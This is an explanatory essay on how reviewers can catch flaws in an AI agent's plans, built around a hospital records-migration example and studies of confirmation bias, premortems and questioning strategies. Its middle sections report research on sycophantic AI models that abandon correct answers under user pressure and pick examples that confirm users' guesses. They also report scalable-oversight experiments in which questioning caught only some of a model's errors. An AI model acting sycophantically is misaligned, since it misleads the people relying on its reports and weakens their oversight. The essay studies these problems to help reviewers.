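A manager who stops at the first good answer makes 1,322 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the 1,400 she would make by asking a single question, and she approves more than twice as many flawed plans. If she requires three good answers, her approvals are very reliable, but she rejects more than a quarter of the sound plans. If approving a flawed plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, she does best by requiring two good answers out of three, which results in 656 mistakes. If a flawed plan could cause patients to miss dialysis, she might still prefer to require three.

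The ratio of 1.5 applies to someone who knows only that the manager approved the plan after asking up to three questions. The manager also knows which answers were poor. She should be 92% confident in the plan if the first answer is good, 63% if the first is poor and the second good, and only 20% if the first two are poor and the third good. In that last case, approving the plan would be a clear mistake.

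A manager who stops at a good answer is misled only if she discounts the earlier ones, perhaps by deciding that the agent misunderstood the question. She then ends up 92% confident however many attempts it took. The director can avoid the same mistake by reading the whole transcript, not just the answer that came before the approval.

The manager may also stop sooner than she intended. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) describes an experiment in which people could view up to 40 paintings in the same unfamiliar style and had to stop as soon as they knew whether they liked the style. In this and three further studies, people formed judgments faster than expected. A manager who plans to ask ten questions could similarly feel satisfied after three. Confidence probably makes stopping early more likely. In the second dot experiment, people who were more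 confident in their first choice spent less time looking at either patch, even though they couldn't end the trial early.

### When control helps

Control also helps, because people can look for the evidence they need. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) compared people who chose their own evidence with people who received it. MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment and describe the procedure in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* People had to learn which of two channels a television antenna would receive, depending on its size, its angle or both. Active learners designed antennas and saw which channel each one received, while passive learners saw antennas that a computer generated at random. A third group, the yoked learners, saw the same antennas that an active learner had designed.

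Active learners did best when the channel depended on only one feature, such as size. MacDonald and Frank found this advantage among 52 people they recruited online, and it was larger than in the original study (0.73 standard deviations compared with 0.47). In another experiment, yoked learners also did worse than active learners, even though both groups had seen the same antennas.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the difference to what each person was trying to find out. Someone who suspects that the channel changes at a certain size can try antennas just above and just below that size. Those antennas are much less useful to a yoked learner who has a different size in mind. The same habit of testing one's own hypothesis can lead a reviewer to ask confirmatory questions, but here it helps people learn. In MacDonald and Frank's experiments, active learners whose antennas were closer to the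 true dividing line tended to learn the rule better.

Similarly, a manager who suspects that the copy mishandles repeating appointments can ask about a patient with 36 sessions, then one with two, and then one who cancelled a session in the middle. Each answer helps her choose the next question. The director can read the same exchange, but he will learn less from it if he is worried about something else, such as appointments that two clinics share.

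The advantage depends on having roughly the right idea of what to look for. In the original study, it disappeared when the channel depended on a combination of size and angle. MacDonald and Frank attribute this to a mismatch between the true rule and the rules people had in mind. In their own study, active learners still did better with the combined rule, though by a smaller margin, so the advantage may not always disappear.

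A plan can also fail because of a combination of conditions. Suppose the copy loses an appointment only if the appointment repeats and two clinics share it. The manager could ask about repeating appointments at a single clinic and about single appointments that two clinics share, and be told truthfully that both transfer correctly. If she is looking for one cause at a time, she may never ask about repeating appointments that two clinics share.

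How the planner presents a plan can affect which ideas the reviewer considers. *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning* (Markant, 2019) found that the way a task represented its features influenced the rules people thought of, with lasting effects. The paper also notes that evidence for self-directed learning outside the laboratory is mixed. The hospital agent's summary describes the trial copy by the number of records, so the manager may look for missing records but not for missing repetition rules.

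A reviewer may benefit from seeing some examples before choosing what to ask about. In another of MacDonald and Frank's experiments, some people saw random antennas first and then designed their own, while others did the reverse. Those who saw the random antennas first improved more and designed more informative antennas. Before she starts asking questions, the manager could look at a few appointments drawn at random from the old system, alongside their copies in the new one. A small sample might not include a dialysis patient, but it could easily include some other appointment that repeats.

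## Questioning an AI system about its own answers

Unlike the hospital's technician, an AI agent may have no reason to keep quiet about the odd appointments, but it can still be sycophantic, tending to agree with the views a user states or implies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes training on people's ratings of answers as one likely cause, because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. If the manager asks, "The repeating appointments all copied across, didn't they?", the agent may say yes more because of her wording than because of anything it has checked.

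### How easily AI systems change their answers

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each model 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had done something wrong. They then added a remark from the user and asked for the verdict again. To isolate the effect of the remark, they also ran each conversation without it. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models reversed their verdicts when the remark was included.

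| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the verdict without giving a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Whether a model gave way to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to whether it gave way to a challenge. A manager who asks GPT-5 mini "Are you sure?" and sees it keep its answer could easily conclude that its answers don't depend on her opinion, and then get it to change its answer by telling it what she thinks.

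A change of answer is also hard to interpret. Huang and Zhang repeated the test with arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A reversal from the first model is useful evidence, but one from the second might have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The manager can't tell from the new answer alone which kind of reversal it is, so she should ask what the agent rechecked.

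A stated opinion swayed the models most on stories where their own verdicts varied from one run to the next. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories where its verdicts varied most, and 17.5 points on those where it had given the same verdict in all 21 trial runs. Claude Opus 5 wasn't swayed even on stories where its verdicts varied. If agents behave similarly when they discuss plans, many of them will agree most readily about the parts they know least about, such as the repeating appointments.

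In most plan reviews, though, the manager likes the plan the agent has proposed and isn't pushing it to reverse itself. Huang and Zhang have some evidence on this situation too, from a test that started with a verdict the model seldom gave. When asked again, models usually returned to their normal verdict, but eight out of ten did so less often if the user had endorsed the unusual one. By agreeing with a careless claim, the manager may make the agent less likely to correct it.

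A reviewer can't count on a newer model to be less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose slightly from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. They agreed with its wrong answers more often when it had a warm style. They could check its answers elsewhere, but some never did. Whether they checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer.

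### Answers drawn from the user's own hypothesis

An agreeable AI system can mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths show this with a mathematical argument about a person who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Her initial evidence d₀ gives her a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h*, with probability p(h* | d₀) and tells the chatbot. An honest chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws an example d₁ from p(d | h*), the distribution she would expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats d₁ as independent evidence.

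Her new belief in any hypothesis h, averaged over the hypotheses she might have stated and the examples she might have seen, is

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) ]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that the chatbot produces d₁, and it equals the denominator of the first, so the two cancel. That leaves the sum of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) over all possible examples, which is p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. The truth doesn't appear in the calculation, so the conversation can't move people toward it on average.

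But each person does become surer. Suppose the trial copy ran slowly, and 100 managers think the network (A) and duplicate records (B) are equally likely causes. Half tell a chatbot they suspect A, and half say B. Each example the chatbot can show them points to A 80% of the time if A is the cause and 20% of the time if B is. The cause is actually A.

| Average belief in A | Honest chatbot, all managers | Sycophantic chatbot, managers who said A | Sycophantic chatbot, managers who said B | Sycophantic chatbot, all managers |
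|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one example | 68% | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| After five examples | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

After five examples from the sycophantic chatbot, the managers are on average 90% confident in their initial answers, and half of the managers are wrong. This happens even if none of them is biased, as long as they believe that the examples came from the real world.

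The average stays the same only because people state each hypothesis at a rate that matches their confidence in it. A reviewer who leans toward approval won't do that. Suppose the hospital manager is 80% confident in the plan and asks question B from earlier ("What happens if the backup fails halfway?"). If she has said that the plan looks sound, a sycophantic agent answers as if it were, and her confidence rises to 87% on average. If she has voiced doubts, the agent answers as if the plan were flawed, and her confidence falls to 53%. If 80% of managers in her position said the plan looked sound and 20% voiced doubts, the average would still be 80%. But nearly all of them would probably say it looked sound, so the average would rise to almost 87%, however good or bad the plan was.

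### A rule-discovery game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely the guess was to be right on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of three numbers that fitted the rule, and they guessed again. After three rounds, 504 people had given a final guess. The chatbot's instructions differed across the five groups of participants.

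| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Example for someone who guessed "increasing by two" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | Up to the chatbot | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
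| As it liked, with no special instructions | Up to the chatbot | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was no better at helping people find the rule than the one instructed to confirm their guesses. People's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, and fell by 20.6 with the contradicting one. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points, so they knew they hadn't found it.

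The random group had the most dropouts, and about 16% of its members never gave a final confidence rating. Even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about a quarter. The gap between contradicting and confirming examples is less certain and could be due to chance. Contradicting a guess may not help much when the next guess is only slightly different. For example, the numbers 2, 8, 14 rule out "increasing by two" but not "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong.

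In Wason's version, people were misled by triples they had chosen themselves. Here they only stated a guess, and the chatbot's choice of examples misled them even though every example was true. The hospital manager would be in the same position if she said, "It looks as though the appointments copied across properly. Can you show me a few?" The agent could show her five single appointments, all perfectly copied. If she names a dialysis patient and asks for the number of sessions, the agent has much less freedom to choose what to show her.

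### When an agreeable chatbot still helps

People often listen to an AI system that disagrees with them. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to diagnose imaginary patients and then played them a scripted AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement also made them more confident, while disagreement barely changed their confidence. The study didn't score diagnoses as right or wrong, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements. But it suggests that a sycophantic planner could leave the manager without a warning she would have acted on.

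The best evidence against worrying too much comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, and others decided without one.

The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. On the decisions with right answers, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

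Sycophancy still did some harm. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, and people's choices were about as far apart as without a chatbot. Their ordinary chatbot was about average in sycophancy compared with 54 other models, and sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

In the number game, the chatbot could pick examples that all fit what the person already believed. In the decision experiment, five of every 13 arguments went against the person's leaning, and some of those were probably new to them. A manager who asks an agent about its plan may get some of this benefit, since even an agreeable agent may mention a few risks, though only ones it knows about. However, the chatbot in the decision experiment wasn't answering questions about its own plan.

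### Catching a model's mistakes by questioning it

Researchers who study scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have tested whether questioning a model helps people catch its errors. An early paper, *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman et al., 2022), found that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these tactics had helped.

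In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that people sent the model more messages when they ended up with the wrong answer to a factual question. They sent an average of 5.6 messages when they were wrong and 4.5 when they were right. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. On a reading comprehension test, the number of messages did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

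People probably asked the model more when a question was hard, so this doesn't mean that asking more made them worse. But it does suggest a simpler explanation for the good results, which is that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. A person and a model working this way can do better together than either does alone, without anyone detecting a mistake. That advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

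Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned a 2023 OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. The instructions taught participants how to cross-examine the model, such as by clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether its answer changed.

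People's accuracy rose from 0.55 before the conversation to 0.71 afterwards, but they would have scored 0.75 by accepting the model's original answers. They learned a lot about the questions from the conversations, but not enough about when to distrust the model.

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions. People got 72 of those right, whereas tossing a coin would have got about 96 right. The overall score of 0.71 implies that people were right on about 82% of the other 576 questions. Ignoring the few people who finished undecided, they sided with the model's original answer on roughly 82% of the questions where it was right and 62% of those where it was wrong, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An answer from this model had a 75% chance of being right before anyone questioned it, and about an 80% chance if the questioner ended up agreeing with it.

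Luck also contributed to the 72 successes. Recchia and colleagues read all of these conversations and the participants' notes. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or seemed to have chosen the right answer by mistake. Questioning worked as intended in the remaining 40, where participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both.

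Skilful questioning therefore caught about one in five of the model's errors. This is useful, but it depended partly on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that the same tactics would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception. Models have improved a lot since 2023, which may make their remaining mistakes harder to expose this way. Newer models could also be better at noticing their mistakes when questioned, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

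The participants were at some disadvantage compared with a hospital manager. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, couldn't consult other sources, and had no responsibility for the outcome. Half knew they could earn £6 if an AI system became much more accurate by imitating their methods, but this incentive made no detectable difference.

### Reading the case for both answers first

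Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could read a short argument from the model for each answer before questioning it. This group scored 0.73 after the conversation, compared with 0.69 for the others. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved from their first answers to their second. But people who had seen both arguments moved less toward the model's original answer and did better on the questions where that answer was wrong.

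But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because they were also slower to trust the model on the three in four questions it got right. Whether the benefit outweighs this drawback depends on how often the planner is right and how harmful a mistake would be. When a bad plan could leave dialysis patients without appointments, some extra doubt about good plans is probably worthwhile.

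A manager could try the same thing by first asking the agent for its best case against moving the records that weekend. However, the arguments in the experiment concerned two known answers, one of which had to be wrong. The agent would have to find a weakness in its own plan, and it might offer a minor one.

### Chatting compared with reading

These experiments don't compare questioning with a static review, since everyone who used the model could question it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. In it, 306 people decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations of it, either on a dashboard of charts or by chatting.

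| What people had besides the prediction | Final accuracy | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer when they were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with fixed menu questions | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 minutes |
| The same chat, steered toward the person's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 minutes |
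| Free chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people who could ask GPT-4 anything gave up their own correct answers far more often than those who saw only a prediction, and significantly more often than those with the dashboard. This is overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. They also took almost three times as long as the group with no explanations.

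He and his colleagues suspect that fluent explanations made people feel they understood the system better than they did. The kind of question may have contributed too. Most questions were about why the system had made its prediction, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most. A system can explain a wrong prediction this way as easily as a right one, so the explanation shouldn't have made people much more confident.

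The comparison is imperfect because people could also explore the dashboard, which made it less static than a one-page summary, and because GPT-4 was explaining another system's predictions, whereas a planner answers questions about its own work. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the study.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which the static condition was more like a document. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made systematic errors. Everyone saw charts of how the model worked. Some could ask an AI assistant about them, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. When asked where the model went wrong, participants with the assistant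 were right 34% of the time and those with the list 31%. Guessing would have scored 17%.

The accuracy of people's predictions and their understanding of the model didn't differ significantly either. These results are preliminary, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. People had help only while learning about the model, and didn't use it much, according to Kruschel and colleagues. Being able to ask questions had no obvious advantage over a well-chosen list of answers, though nothing here shows that chatting does harm.

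An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied consultancy, in which an AI system argues for one answer to a question, and that answer is wrong half the time. In the static version, a judge only read the argument. In the interactive version, the judge could also question the system. The results were much the same in both. Judges agreed more often with stronger AI systems, which made the judges less accurate, because those systems argued for wrong answers as often as weaker ones did.

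Conversation may also affect what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either a search engine or a chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents. The share of each person's queries that favoured their existing opinion exceeded the share that went against it by an average of about 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 with the chatbot.

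People made only three or four queries each, so this amounts to about half an extra one-sided query per person. It didn't affect their opinions or the essays they wrote afterwards, perhaps because the chatbot gave balanced answers even to one-sided questions. But chatbot users agreed more strongly with a new article that supported their opinion than with one that opposed it, and this gap was wider than among search engine users. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that queries became more one-sided when the chatbot shared the person's opinion. A manager who chats with an agreeable agent might similarly come to ask easier questions.

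### From single answers to whole plans

None of these experiments asked people to question an AI system about a plan with many steps and a known flaw. They do show that people can trust a wrong answer after a long conversation with the system, even when they know that it makes mistakes and have instructions on how to catch them. But they can't establish how often reviewers would catch flawed plans, because a plan differs from a single answer in ways that could make flaws easier or harder to catch.

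The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that there were two possible answers, so if the model's was wrong, the other was right. Each conversation was about one question, so they also knew which answer to check. The hospital manager has to find the weak part of the plan before she can test what the agent tells her about it. When she splits ten questions between eight familiar conditions and two unusual ones, as in the earlier example, she has a 34% chance of finding a failure, provided every answer about a failing condition reveals the failure. If only one in five such answers did, about the rate at which probing exposed the 2023 model's errors, her chance would be roughly 8%.

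On the other hand, many questions about a plan have answers that someone can check. The 2023 model could only repeat or reconsider what it had learned in training, so people had to judge a claim about Lojban grammar by how well it fitted the model's other claims. The hospital agent can open both systems and count a dialysis patient's sessions. If it reports that count, its tendency to say what the manager wants to hear matters much less than when she asks whether it expects any problems, although she still has to verify that it counted the sessions.

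The manager may also know things the agent doesn't. A manager who has worked on a dialysis ward would notice at once if the agent reported a single session for a patient who should have 36. Bowman and colleagues' participants may have done well because they sometimes knew the answer themselves, whereas Recchia and colleagues chose topics their participants knew little about.

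## Prompting reviewers to ask disconfirming questions

A manager who used to work on a dialysis ward would recognise a missing session immediately, but only if she thought to ask about one. The hospital could give her a prompt, meaning an instruction or question to read before she talks to the agent. The table shows four prompts, from vaguest to most specific.

| Prompt | Wording for the hospital plan | What the manager still has to work out |
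|---|---|---|
| Be critical | "Review this plan carefully and with an open mind." | Where the plan could fail, what to ask, and what a bad answer would sound like |
| Look for disconfirmation | "Ask questions that could show the plan is wrong." | Which flaws to look for |
| Imagine the opposite, or a failure | "It is Monday and patients are arriving without appointments. What went wrong?" | How to find out whether the plan has that flaw |
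| Use these questions | "How many of a dialysis patient's 36 sessions are in the trial copy?" | Whether the list fits this plan, and what the answers mean |

A hospital could print the vaguer prompts on every approval form, because writing them requires no knowledge of the plan. The last one has to come from someone who already suspects a problem with the repeating appointments. That person might still choose a poor question, as Burchell's participants readily did when picking from a list.

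### Telling people to look for disconfirming evidence

In a 1977 study by the psychologists Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney, participants fired particles at shapes on a computer screen and tried to work out why some of the particles stopped. Once they had a hypothesis, they chose between screens that would probably confirm it and screens where they could test an alternative. They mostly chose the screens that would probably confirm it, whether the researchers had told them to confirm the hypothesis, disconfirm it or just test it. But participants who came across clear evidence against a wrong hypothesis usually gave it up, so their main problem was their choice of screens.

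Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, used this task again with more kinds of instruction. Besides telling some people to disconfirm, Carruth tried stressing the consequences of missing something and giving people an alternative hypothesis. Carruth also tried a version of the task about scorpions and spiders, in case a more familiar subject helped. None of this changed how often people chose positive tests.

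Results from Wason's number puzzle are more mixed. Tweney and colleagues (1980) found that they could get people to try triples that broke the rule they had guessed, but these people were no better at finding the correct rule. People did do better on a version with two rules, DAX and MED, which never mentioned disconfirmation. Gorman and Gorman (1984) found that people told to disconfirm solved the puzzle more often than people told to confirm or given no strategy.

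A difference in feedback may explain this. Tweney's participants could announce a rule and hear whether it was right, so a wrong guess did them little harm and taught them something. Gorman and Gorman withheld that feedback, so their participants had to rely on their own tests. The hospital manager also has to rely on her own tests, because nobody will tell her before Monday if she is wrong.

But the instruction that worked in the puzzle could mislead the manager. Participants learned to try cases that their rule excluded, whereas the flaws she needs to find are in conditions she believes are safe. This also makes Carruth's result less discouraging than it looks. The manager needs to choose better positive tests, not run fewer of them.

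### Whether anyone can try to prove themselves wrong

The psychologist Fenna Poletiek raised a more basic objection in 1996. People choose the best hypothesis they can think of, so they expect it to pass any test they devise. To design a test that it will fail, they would have to predict something they don't believe. Poletiek's participants found this strategy impossible to follow, and whether they got a falsifying result depended on how good their hypothesis was, not on how they tried to test it.

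The objection is sound if disconfirming means expecting a bad answer. Suppose the manager is 80% confident in the plan and has a perfect question, one that every sound plan passes and every flawed plan fails. She should still expect a bad answer only 20% of the time. In general, the chance of a bad answer is

P(bad) = 0.8 × P(bad | sound) + 0.2 × P(bad | flawed)

The second term can't exceed 0.2, so if she thinks the plan is more likely than not to fail a question, at least three in eight sound plans must fail it too. "Can you guarantee that nothing will go wrong?" is one such question. A manager who tries too hard to find questions the plan will fail may therefore end up with tough-sounding ones that reveal little about whether the plan is sound.

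She can avoid this problem by considering what answer a flawed plan would produce, even if she doesn't believe this plan is flawed. She can fully expect to hear "36" and still see that "1" would be a disaster.

It may also help that the plan isn't the reviewer's own. In *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, Cowley (2015) answers Poletiek with evidence that people can look for refuting cases when the hypothesis belongs to an imaginary other participant. Considering an alternative rule then helped them get from a refutation to the right answer. A reviewer starts with this advantage, but she may lose some of it as she comes to like the plan, which becomes partly hers if she spends a month telling the clinics how good the new system will be.

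### Considering the opposite

A reviewer can also imagine that the facts point the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this idea in two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a comparison group only to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

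Both ways of raising the opposite possibility reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. That appeal put more pressure on people to behave well, so the advantage probably didn't come from participants trying to please the researchers. A more likely explanation is that biased people already think they are being fair, so they see nothing to change when told to be fair. The second experiment is more relevant to reviewers because it tested how people test a belief, not just how they read the results.

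In the experiment on social issues, participants were instructed to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The manager could ask herself a similar question about the agent's answers. If she is impressed when the agent says that the record counts matched, she can ask whether she would have rejected the plan had the counts differed by two. If she would have put the difference down to a couple of duplicate records, the matching counts are only weak evidence for the plan.

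The technique also works on some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. If the agent predicts in its summary that the copying will take nine hours, the manager could list reasons why nine might be too few before she agrees to the timetable.

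### Asking for too many reasons

Asking a reviewer to list as many objections as she can may increase her bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that listing many alternatives can worsen hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once its outcome is known. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers then told most of them either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had, and asked some of those students to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

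In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed if they hadn't known it.

| What the students knew and did | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won | 58% |
| Knew, and were asked for two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew, and were asked for ten | 68% |

The students asked for ten counterarguments came up with almost nine on average, far more than anyone else, yet they were the most convinced that the war could only have gone one way. They rated the task much harder than the students asked for two did (a median of 6 compared with 3 on a seven-point scale), and the harder a student found it, the more inevitable the outcome seemed. Sanna and colleagues conclude that people treat the difficulty as evidence, reasoning that if things could have gone differently in many ways,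 those ways would be easier to think of.

The benefit of asking for two is less certain. Students asked for two gave slightly lower probabilities than those who had listed nothing, but with about 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the manager tries to list ten ways the move could fail and gets stuck after four, she may decide that the plan is safer than she thought. If she had already run ten such moves, getting stuck would be some evidence for that. But if she doesn't know how the old system stores repeating appointments, getting stuck mostly reflects her own lack of knowledge.

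People seem to be less misled by the difficulty of thinking of alternatives when they recognise that it may come from their own lack of knowledge. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports two similar studies, one on the 2000 US presidential election and one on a college football game. People listed either four or twelve ways the result could have been different. Those who listed twelve showed more hindsight bias, but the trend reversed among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. A prompt could therefore ask the manager for two or three possible failures and add that running out of ideas may only mean she needs to talk to someone who knows the old system.

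All of this concerns judgments about the past. The manager doesn't yet know how a plan will turn out, but she expects a particular outcome, and the same feeling of difficulty could mislead her about it.

### Premortems

The best-known prompt of this kind for plans is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in "Performing a Project Premortem" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007). In a premortem, the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas teams usually ask what might go wrong.

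*The premortem*, an online review of the method, describes the steps. A leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are recorded. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software team pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

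At the hospital, the prompt might be "It's Monday at noon and the move has been a disaster. Why?" The manager has to picture patients rather than record counts. If she imagines a waiting room full of people whose appointments have vanished, she may wonder which ones would vanish. That gives her a specific flaw to ask about, much as looking for MED triples led people to cases they would otherwise have ignored.

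The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. According to *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington showed that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein's article, which relied on the experiment, reported that imagining this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

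Several later studies measured confidence in a plan. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, described in *The premortem*, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined a success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between premortems done alone and in a group, so a manager who reviews plans by herself could probably use one too.

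Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan deserves it. Suppose two managers each review 100 plans, of which 80 are sound. One does a premortem, becomes less confident, and rejects 22 plans without getting any better at telling which are flawed. The other asks question B ("What happens if the backup fails halfway?") and rejects the 22 plans that get a poor answer.

| | Gloomier manager | Manager who asks question B |
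|---|---|---|
| Plans rejected | 22 | 22 |
| Flawed plans approved | About 16 | 6 |
| Sound plans rejected | About 18 | 8 |

A researcher who recorded only how often each manager said no would think the two prompts worked equally well.

In the lockdown experiment, confidence rose again after students proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and it rose most in the premortem group. This is reasonable if the solutions were good. But the manager might think of three problems, hear the agent promise to fix each one, and feel that the plan has been thoroughly tested, even though none of the three involved the repetition rules.

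### Whether premortems find real flaws

Two studies looked at more than confidence. In one, according to *The premortem*, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams totalling 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they recommended better changes.

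The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. The premortem teams were better at finding those risks too. Of these experiments, this one therefore comes closest to testing whether a prompt exposes a plan's real flaws. However, the teams were looking for risks and had no decision to make about the plan. They also worked in groups of four to six, where one person can supply knowledge that another lacks.

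Peabody's master's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), tested plans by carrying them out. In one experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, planning half the exercises with a premortem and half with a standard military method. They committed fewer fouls after a premortem and were less likely to fixate on one approach. But the number of reasons and solutions people produced did not differ significantly between a premortem and simply imagining the worst case. Thinking concretely about failure may matter more than Klein's particular wording.

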